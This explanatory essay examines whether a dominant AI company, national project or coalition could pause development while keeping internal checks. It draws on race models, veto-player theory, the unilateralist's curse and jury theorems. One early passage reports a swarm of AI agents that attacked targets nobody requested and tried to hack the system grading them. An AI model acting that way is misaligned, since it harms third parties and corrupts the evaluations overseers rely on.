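# Unified command and internal checks in a dominant AI actor

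## What a dominant AI actor is and what people hope or fear from it

A dominant AI actor is a company, government project or coalition so far ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) that no rival can soon catch up. None exists today, but writers on AI policy discuss the possibility because an actor with no close rivals could slow down when danger appeared without being overtaken. If such an actor's researchers saw signs that their next model was dangerous, who inside the project could halt the work? If its leader refused, who could object, and with what effect?

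An actor's *lead* is the time its nearest rival would need to reach the leader's current capabilities. A world is *unipolar* if one actor dominates and *multipolar* if it has several comparable actors. A *pause* is a deliberate halt or delay in training, using or releasing more capable models. It can apply to only some of these activities, as when a company withholds a model from the public while its own staff keep using it. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a single theft can eliminate a lead.

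*Coherence* is an actor's ability to reach one decision, carry it out everywhere and keep to it. To pause, managers must decide to stop on evidence that may be ambiguous, every team with access to the computers must stop, and the decision must survive weeks of pressure from customers, investors or ministers to restart. *Internal checks* are people or bodies inside the actor who can see, question, delay or block what its leaders want, such as a board that can dismiss the chief executive or a safety team that must approve every release. Coherence and internal checks can conflict, because a body able to block a reckless order may also be able to block a prudent one.

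### Honest errors and abuse of power

Internal checks do two jobs, one of which is to catch honest errors. A leader who wants a safe result may still misread a test, or never hear of a warning that junior staff have noticed. AI developers have many chances to make such errors, because AI systems can do things that nobody at the developer intended. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a case involving Anthropic's competitor OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents, meaning models that act on computers by themselves, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded their performance. Amodei adds that similar though less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

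The other job is to block abuse, where the leader knows exactly what the AI is doing and intends to use it for private ends, such as escaping dismissal or seizing political power.

Checking for error and checking for abuse require different powers. To catch errors, a reviewer mainly needs information and a way to reach the leader, who will want to hear about them. A reviewer whom the leader appoints and can overrule may do this well. The same reviewer is nearly useless against abuse, because the leader can dismiss the reviewer or conceal the plan. A check on abuse requires a position that the leader cannot take away and some control over the computers, model weights and staff cooperation that the plan depends on.

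Many real disputes would probably not be clear cases of error or abuse. A leader may take a warning seriously and still go on, sincerely believing that a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. More information would not change this leader's mind, and there is no plot to expose. It is much harder to decide whether colleagues should be able to block the leader in such a case.

### The hope and the fear

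Some people hope that an AI developer without close rivals would stop racing and use its lead to work on safety. In a close race, a developer that stops must expect somebody else to carry on. Roger Dearnaley gave a numerical example in a comment on a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If a developer sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome when it builds quickly itself, and only 60 percent when anyone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. A long lead can make pausing the better choice, because a rival is less likely to catch up. Suppose, for illustration, that careful work during a pause would raise the developer's own chance to 90 percent, and let *p* be the chance that a rival overtakes it in the meantime. Pausing then gives 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.6*p*, which is better than 0.8 whenever *p* is below one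 third. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He wants companies and governments to gain that time by coordinating, whereas those who put their hope in a dominant actor expect its lead to provide the time.

People fear that one group could become dominant and answer to nobody. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this could happen. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, must decide what its systems will obey. By default, the project's governing board has the last word. If AGI then improves itself quickly into something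 far beyond human ability, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers and prevent anyone else from catching up. Forethought calls this speculative, but thinks it plausible enough to plan for. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that the absence of rivals, which lets an actor pause, also means there are no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expects the present race to end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its multipolar remedy is to make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up, and delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Concentrated control also draws objections before any actor is dominant. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial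 race makes the dangers worse, but objects to giving the head of one company so much power over the pace.

### How far apart developers are in December 2026

The world is multipolar at present. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In this passage, which StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei explains that because leads are so short, he considers it a substantial step for Anthropic to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Amodei would like an extra year or two, which is far longer than the usual lead among US companies and at least as long as the usual lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing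 the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei still thinks the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions. The two views are compatible if the precautions take weeks or months.

Test results are consistent with a close race. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November *Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. Such scores can understate a lead because a developer may have stronger models that it has not released.

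The United States has a wide lead over China in AI computing power but a much narrower one in the models themselves. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise describes democracies as holding a substantial lead in computing power, with Chinese laboratories not far behind in model intelligence. Mantell and Stewart report that on cybersecurity, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) does about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States has no competitive alternative to Chinese open-weight models at the price and performance customers want. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat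 as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap in models could be as much as nine months as American restrictions tighten.

A leader considering a pause needs to know how long its rival would take to catch up from now on, which none of these figures quite measures. A rival whose models match the leader's from six months ago will reach the leader's current level in six months only if it advances as fast as the leader did. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own computers, talent and data from what they derive from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The House Homeland Security Committee likewise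 concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, an American pause would also slow the supply of new capabilities to copy, and the gap might close more slowly than the count in months suggests. It would close faster if China stole the weights of American models.

### Why the question matters before anyone dominates

Once an AI actor is dominant, it has little reason to accept new limits, because nobody can easily impose them. The rules that bind it will mostly be those it kept from when it was one developer among several, or those its founders set at the start.

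One proposal for such a start is the first item in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). It calls for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" (a reference to the American project that built the first atomic bombs) to race to AGI. The Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended multiyear contracting authority for the executive branch and a top-priority rating from the secretary of defense for the project's supplies. Both measures serve speed and scale, but the recommendation contains nothing about who could halt the work.

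The argument over government control has become sharper in 2026. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not hold. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagrees, and describes calls for central management as recurring with every major technology. Forethought doubts that the choice will stay open for long. It expects that if a private company reaches AGI first, its government will probably step in anyway and set up a government project in haste, without foreign partners.

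One argument for waiting is that nobody knows which kind of actor will lead or how fast AI will improve, so rules written now may fit an actor that never appears. But uncertainty can also be a reason to prepare. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a paper from the research organization RAND that advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open because the path is so unclear. Forethought would make any international project's first constitution temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, as the founders of the satellite organization Intelsat did. This avoids having to settle everything in advance, but the project may be far more powerful at the renegotiation than it was at the signing.

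### Company, national project and coalition

Three kinds of actor might come to dominate, and the chain of command differs in each.

A company's chief executive is in command but answers to a board of directors and, ultimately, to the largest shareholders. Forethought warns that an AGI from a private developer would by default follow either the chief executive or the company's system of governance. Even if it followed the system of governance, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it once the AGI was running. Yet a company is the least likely of the three to turn a lead into lasting rule, because the government of its country has far more force, can watch what the company does and can take it over.

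In a national project, the chain of command would end with the head of government. Under the Commission's plan, the US president and the executive branch would be in charge, with leading AI, cloud and data center companies as contractors. Company managers would presumably run much of the daily work, so an order to stop would have to pass from officials to several firms through their contracts. Forethought prefers a government-run project to a company-run one, arguing that democratic institutions, unlike corporate ones, have experience holding political power in check. No higher authority could take over such a project, but other countries could restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts that chip factories need.

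In an international coalition, the member governments command jointly. Forethought favors a coalition of democracies with weighted, fixed votes. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Giving each person a vote would let a member gain power by increasing its population, which might become easy if digital minds counted as citizens. Joint command provides a check because the other members can resist a government that turns authoritarian. It also makes it less clear who could order a halt overnight. That power might lie with a director, a vote of the members, or the country hosting the data centers, which could cut their electricity regardless of the voting rules.

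Outsiders would have the least power to restrain the coalition, because it could include the whole chain of chip suppliers and most of the states able to threaten it. Restraining it would therefore depend more on its internal checks.

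## The argument that a single leader must also be a unified one

People who hope for a dominant AI actor expect it to slow down when danger appears. People who fear one want internal checks on whoever runs it. The following argument suggests that nobody can have both:

1. A large lead gives an AI actor time to spare.
2. The actor would spend this time on safety.
3. To spend it, the actor must decide to slow down and make the decision stick.
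4. Only an actor under unified command can do that.
5. Unified command removes the internal checks that critics of power concentration demand.

Power concentration means that very few people hold political, economic or military control. If all five premises are true, the safety case for a dominant actor requires an actor that critics of power concentration would reject. Anyone who wants both the pause and the checks must show that at least one premise is false. The first two premises concern rivals and motives, which researchers have modeled in some detail. Their models treat each developer as one person, so they contain almost nothing about the last two premises.

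### How a lead becomes time to spare

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the first premise a precise form. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

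Suppose that every team knows every team's capability and that the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*, so its AI would work with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile when *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently when *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the second team will not try to overtake. At *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. At *e* = 0.5, the same lead allows 0.6. A leader whose lead is at least *e* can take every precaution and still win, which is how the model represents dominance.

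The danger also depends on the number of teams, the enmity between them and what they know. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to races with *μ* = 0.5, where cutting precautions can outweigh any difference in skill. The last three columns give the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
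| 2 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this is because the leading team tends to have a smaller advantage when there are more teams. The average gap between the best and second-best of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1). Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer. The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

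In that model each team chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern, called pacing, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. This closely resembles what people hope for from a dominant actor. If the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk only pacing is. Even during a pause, models already beyond the safe level continue to create risk.

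Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' apparently opposite finding comes from a model in which teams choose only once, so knowing rivals' capabilities only tells a team who is within reach. When rivals can react to each other, they can also use that knowledge to respond to a breach.

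A large lead may be less secure than either model implies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race between states in which the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. A rival that saw itself losing would have good reason to attack the leader's data centers or steal its research before the work was finished. They think the rival would hold back only if it did not grasp the stakes, did not know how far ahead the leader was, or thought it might still win. In the last case the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare. Katzke and Futerman accept that this objection is much weaker if AI improves military power gradually.

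No developer seems to have a large enough lead at present. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic thinks a pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Better evidence on the first premise would come from watching how fast rivals gain on a developer that has actually slowed, and how much of that gain comes from theft. Anthropic's six-week delay may be a small test.

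Both race models make the *unitary-actor assumption*, that an organization decides and acts like a single person. A team in *Racing to the Precipice* has one set of preferences and one safety level, and choosing that level is enough to put every precaution in place. The model does not cover what happens if the board wants *s* = 0.9, the chief executive wants 0.5 and the engineers deliver 0.3.

### Whether the leader would spend the time on safety

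If rivalry makes developers hurry, a developer without rivals should slow down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how large this effect might be. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of computing power used to make models more capable would stretch this to 69 months.

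Racing is riskier than the common limit because each company wants to win the commercial prize and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for all. If racing at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. If it carries a 25 percent risk, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap. The contest explains less of the gap if each company is first made to bear the whole danger. Averaged over both orders of making these two changes, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap when the risk is 75 percent and 44 percent when it is 25 percent.

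On Gan's assumptions, a sole developer would slow down out of self-interest, because it would have no contest to win and no other company to share the danger with. This is good support for the second premise. However, the developer would choose the pace that was best for itself, without counting what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. The public might well want it to go even slower.

The behavioral evidence is weaker. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward. Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The results did not support the main hypotheses. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent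 than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

An unplanned further analysis found that players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often and players who were ahead less often. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). This effect was for players who had just chosen Safe. The estimate for those who had just chosen Unsafe was slightly in the opposite direction, so a leader who got ahead by taking risks may not take fewer once ahead. The players were also individuals, with no colleagues or investors to persuade.

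Forethought, in its comparison of one Western AGI project with several, gives two reasons why a project without Western competitors might not slow down. First, teams can still race inside a single project, because two groups that each want to train the next model have some of the same motives as two companies. Second, if a government creates the project to reach AGI before China, the reason for funding it is also an argument against pausing. Pausing could then be harder than it would have been for separate companies, even with a longer lead. The lead might not grow anyway, since China could merge its own projects in response or try harder to steal model weights. Forethought adds that regulation could curb racing between several projects, and that competitors sometimes try to outdo each other on safety.

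A leading AI company has its own reasons to continue development. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slower pace. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he concedes that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field. He wants the industry to slow down, but considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

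That last reason would be much weaker if one country or coalition became so strong that no hostile power could compete with it militarily. Some people therefore argue that AI development should pause by the time the world becomes unipolar in this sense, and preferably sooner. The dominant party could use its existing AI systems for the fairly narrow job of keeping the peace and preventing anyone from building superintelligence. Building superintelligence itself would be much more dangerous, because people would have to trust each generation of AI to design the next, long after they had stopped understanding how the systems worked. With no race to win, the dominant party would have little reason to take this risk for decades.

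The people in charge might still be tempted to keep making AI more capable, since doing so would have just won them the contest and their AI advisers might recommend it. Whoever comes to dominate may also care more about keeping power than about making the world better. Such a ruler might pause, since a more capable AI could threaten the ruler's own position, but would have no reason to use the time for alignment or ever to end the pause. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, MichaelDickens (2026) argues that an early pause would be hard to arrange, but easier than one at human-level AI. If so, anyone who relies on a future dominant actor to pause is passing up a better chance to get a pause.

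The second premise is about motives, and the best evidence would be how leading developers have used their leads. A project's founding documents also matter, because a cautious director could cite a law that names the conditions for stopping, while the director's opponents could cite one that requires the project to beat China.

### What a pause requires of an organization

Gan's scenario suggests that a leader that used its lead to give its safety researchers more computers, without slowing down, would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than one that slowed down. If every racing company puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 percent, the risk falls from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. Slowing to the common pace brings it down to 4.1 percent. These figures depend heavily on assumed inputs, but they show why the third premise is about slowing down. Gan also assumes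 that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only about the last 3 of the 18 months at full speed, so the leader would have to hold back just when its results were most impressive.

Whether this requires unified command depends on what "unified" means. An organization can be unified in four ways: its members can agree on their aims, reach a single decision, carry it out everywhere, and keep to it over time.

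A pause requires little agreement on aims. A safety researcher may fear losing control of the next model, a lawyer may fear lawsuits, and a security officer may fear that spies will copy the weights. All three can support the same pause. Their differences matter later, when someone has to say whether the problem is solved.

A pause requires a decision, but one person need not make it. The *power to stop* an activity is the authority and practical ability to halt it, while the *power to proceed* is the authority and practical ability to start, continue or resume it. If a training run can proceed only while five officials all consent, any one of them can stop it. If the run continues until all five agree to halt it, any one of them can keep it going. Disagreement therefore makes the default outcome more likely, so unified command is most needed in organizations where work continues unless somebody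 orders a halt.

One reasonable reply is that a dominant actor has to keep its lead until a pause would do the most good, and five officials who can each stop the work may use up that lead on false alarms. Somebody must decide when to slow down and when not to. This seems to me the best argument for the fourth premise, though it supports the need for good judgment about timing more directly than the need for a single commander.

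A pause needs coherence most when it is carried out, because one team that carries on can defeat it. Suppose twenty teams can each start a large training run, and each has a 95 percent chance of obeying an order to stop. If their choices are independent, the chance that all twenty obey is about 36 percent. Central control over the computers would improve these odds. It would give somebody great power, but that person would only need to be able to switch machines off, and staff could obey every order to stop without obeying every order to build. Developers can halt at least some of their work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach forced the company to pause its model training. Staff probably obey more readily after a frightening incident than after an ambiguous test result.

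Unified command can make a pause harder to sustain. A chief executive who can order a halt alone can also lift it alone, whether under pressure from investors or after a change of mind. An internal check that requires other people's consent to restart makes the pause harder to abandon. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A leader's personal resolve does not meet that standard, because outsiders cannot inspect it and a successor may not share it.

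Records of real halts would help test the third and fourth premises if they showed who gave the order, which teams kept working, how long the halt lasted and who ended it. Companies, governments and nuclear forces have all had to stop operations quickly, some under a single commander and some under several.

### Which checks unified command would remove

Critics of power concentration have strong reasons to want checks inside a dominant actor. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup far more likely. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of those few. A race makes this worse, because the project must work quickly and in secret, without public input. A pause would also depend on these few people. Katzke and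 Futerman's model of the race treats each state as a single rational agent. They look inside the state mainly when discussing the concentration of power, where they consider what would follow if one company, project leader or part of the security establishment controlled the superintelligence.

Forethought doubts that checks inside a single project would last, because they would be policies that the project's leaders could reverse. Competing companies, by contrast, restrain each other whether they want to or not. Yet Forethought does not regard dominance and checks as contradictory. It thinks a well-designed, accountable project is possible, although it has seen no convincing plan for one.

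The fifth premise follows only if the checks that get in the way of a pause are the same ones that catch errors and abuse. Some checks catch errors or abuse without delaying a pause, so an actor could keep them and still halt within an hour. For example, a reviewer with full information but no veto can catch errors without delaying anything. A safety team that must approve each training run can block a reckless order to start one, but cannot block an order to stop.

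Other checks can both prevent abuse and obstruct a pause. A board that can dismiss the chief executive may remove one who is plotting to seize power, or one whose pause is costing investors too much. A requirement that the board approve long halts can get in the way of a pause, but it can also guard against abuse. A leader could announce a pause, withdraw the best model from customers and the public, and let a small circle of allies keep using it. Someone with the authority to question the halt might discover this.

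The overlap is largest for general powers over the leader, such as dismissal and control of the budget, and smallest for powers that apply only to starting or resuming work. The general powers are also the hardest for a determined leader to get around, so they matter most against abuse. How far the fifth premise holds therefore depends on whether narrower powers, such as a veto over restarting or control of the model weights, can restrain a leader who means to abuse the project. Cases in which one body blocked both a reckless advance and a prudent halt would support the premise, while cases in which a body could block only the reckless advance would weaken it.

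## Who can stop and who must agree

When the people who must agree on a change disagree, the default stands. A demand for more checks on an AI project can therefore mean two opposite things. Requiring another person's consent to start training runs leads to fewer runs, while requiring it to stop them leads to fewer halts.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines a general version of this problem, in which decision makers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. It argues that how an organization arranges its decision makers affects both the errors they make and how those errors add up.

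### Five reviewers and one training run

Suppose five reviewers examine every large training run. Each flags a dangerous run with probability 0.6 and a safe one with probability 0.1, and their errors are independent. A single reviewer deciding alone would halt 60 percent of dangerous runs and 10 percent of safe ones. With all five, the percentages depend on how many flags it takes to halt a run.

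Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, use the following formula. If each of *n* people votes yes with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them do so is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of *n*.

If one flag is enough to stop a run, a dangerous run goes ahead only when all five reviewers miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent, so the reviewers stop about 99 percent of dangerous runs. A safe run goes ahead only when all five clear it. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so they also stop about 41 percent of safe runs.

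If a halt takes a majority of the five, the chance of halting a dangerous run is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or 68 percent. Replacing 0.6 with 0.1 and 0.4 with 0.9 gives the chance of halting a safe run, 0.9 percent. If a halt takes all five, the chance is 0.6⁵, or 8 percent, for a dangerous run and 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent, for a safe one.

| Flags needed to halt a run | Dangerous runs caught | Safe runs halted |
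|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 0.001% |
| One reviewer alone | 60% | 10% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. When all must agree to a halt, they do far worse at catching dangerous runs than one of them would alone, but when any two can order a halt, they stop dangerous runs more reliably than a single reviewer and raise fewer false alarms. This is a problem for the claim that only an actor under unified command can pause, because this group has no commander.

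Sah and Stiglitz call an organization a *hierarchy* if a project needs approval at every level, and a *polyarchy* if any one unit can approve it. In their hierarchy anyone can stop a project and nobody can proceed alone, so the word may mislead readers who expect a boss who gives orders. This hierarchy corresponds to the top row of the table. In a polyarchy anyone can proceed alone, so a run stops only if all five object, as in the row for five flags.

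### Veto players and the default

These reviewers all want to halt dangerous runs and no others, so they disagree only when some of them make mistakes. Colleagues in a real project also want different things. In political science, Tsebelis (1995), *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a *veto player* as a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Let *A*ᵢ be the set of policies that player *i* prefers to the present one. The players can agree only on policies in the overlap of all these sets, *W* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ, which Tsebelis calls the *winset*. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. The argument assumes that the players know what they want and do not change their minds. The simplest version also assumes that each player judges a policy only by its distance from their favorite.

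In a hypothetical company, training runs at 100 on a scale from 0 (a complete halt) to 100 (full speed). The chief executive would like 40 and the board 90. The chief executive would prefer any slower pace to the current one, including a halt, but the board would prefer only paces between 80 and 100, so the two cannot agree to slow down by more than a fifth. Giving a veto to the head of safety, who would like 10, doesn't change this limit, because the head of safety would accept any slower pace and the board would still reject anything below 80.

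Suppose now that training has stopped and the same people must agree to restart it. The chief executive and the board could agree on any pace below 80. The head of safety prefers a halt to any pace above 20, so if the head of safety also has a veto, the project can restart only at 20 or below. This third veto makes a pause much harder to end, even though it did nothing to bring one about.

Tsebelis mostly writes of the status quo but notes that "default solution", meaning whatever happens if nobody agrees on anything else, would be more accurate. The ability to decide quickly is most valuable when the default is harmful. A dangerous training run that continues until somebody halts it is a harmful default, and an organization can change it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before developers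 continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behavior. Under such a rule, a run without adequate documentation stops, and nobody has to persuade others to stop it. Much would depend on who judges the documents, because if the manager who wants the run also approves them, the run still continues until somebody halts it.

An organization can also set different defaults for different activities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and release to the public. A project could let small experiments continue unless somebody objects, but require several people to consent to a release. But halting is not always the safe default, because stopping a system that defends hospitals or power grids against hackers could do harm within hours.

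### Keeping a pause in force

Suppose the project has paused, but five of its units each have enough computers to resume work alone. If each independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly resuming, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If *N* people can each take a harmful step alone, and each mistakes it for a good one with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them takes it is *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The formula assumes that their errors are independent and that they all want what is best for everyone. The harm can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless, because only the most optimistic person has to think the step is wise.

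The risk of a breach grows with the length of the pause. If each unit reconsidered from scratch every week, a six-week pause would involve 30 decisions, and the chance of a breach would be 96 percent. Real decisions are less independent, since a unit that held back last week will probably hold back this week too. But a unit may change its mind when circumstances change. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. Others had probably kept the same secret. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany might be building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project.

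The 41 percent chance of a breach equals the share of safe runs that the five reviewers halt when any one of them can do so. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same whether one person can launch a joint effort or spoil it. But a mistaken halt usually sets work back some weeks, whereas a mistaken restart might do permanent damage.

Requiring units to agree before a restart greatly reduces the risk of a mistaken one. The chance falls to 0.9 percent if a majority of the five units must agree, and to 0.001 percent if all five must. Vetoes can thus keep a pause in place without a commander. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists similarly agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for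 resuming the work. This suggests that a pause can hold without unified command, although the moratorium lasted less than a year and the microbiologists probably had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

One objection to *The Unilateralist's Curse* is that acting alone often turns out well. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes the paper's own concession that history does not clearly support its advice to conform. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. The objection seems weaker for restarting a dangerous project than for raising an alarm,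 because a unit that fails to get consent this month can ask again next month, while the others may be unable to undo its restart.

A partial pause also needs a rule for what counts as resuming. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern in August 2026: OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that afterwards OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Whoever decides which runs are small then has some of the power to decide whether training proceeds.

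### When all the reviewers miss the same thing

A famous argument for majority voting is the first *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that the members of a group err independently and that each is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. The formula given earlier, with *k* set to the smallest number that makes a majority, then gives the chance that the majority is right. This chance rises toward certainty as the group grows. In the example, 5 reviewers voting by majority catch 68 percent of dangerous runs, and 25 would catch 85 percent.

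Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a majority vote is less reliable than a single reviewer when a danger is subtle enough for most experts to miss. If each reviewer has a 40 percent chance of noticing it, five voting by majority catch it only 32 percent of the time, and a larger group would do even worse. If one flag is enough to stop the run, the five catch it 92 percent of the time. This is a strong argument for letting individuals stop a run, because most specialists may well not have learned to see the problems in a new kind of AI system.

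Independence is a demanding assumption. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who vote in secret and never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they rely on the same evidence. For example, five reviewers who read the same test report will all miss any problem the test missed. Pressure within a small group can also lead its members to make the same errors.

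If the reviewers share a blind spot and never flag 30 percent of dangerous runs, no voting rule can catch more than 70 percent. Suppose each reviewer still flags 60 percent of all dangerous runs, as before, which is six out of seven of those outside the blind spot. If one flag is enough to stop a run, the share caught drops from 99 to 70 percent. Under majority rule it stays at 68 percent, and under unanimity it rises from 8 to 32 percent because the reviewers now agree more often. Letting any one reviewer stop a run works well in the original example because each may notice what the other four have missed, and a shared blind spot removes much of that benefit.

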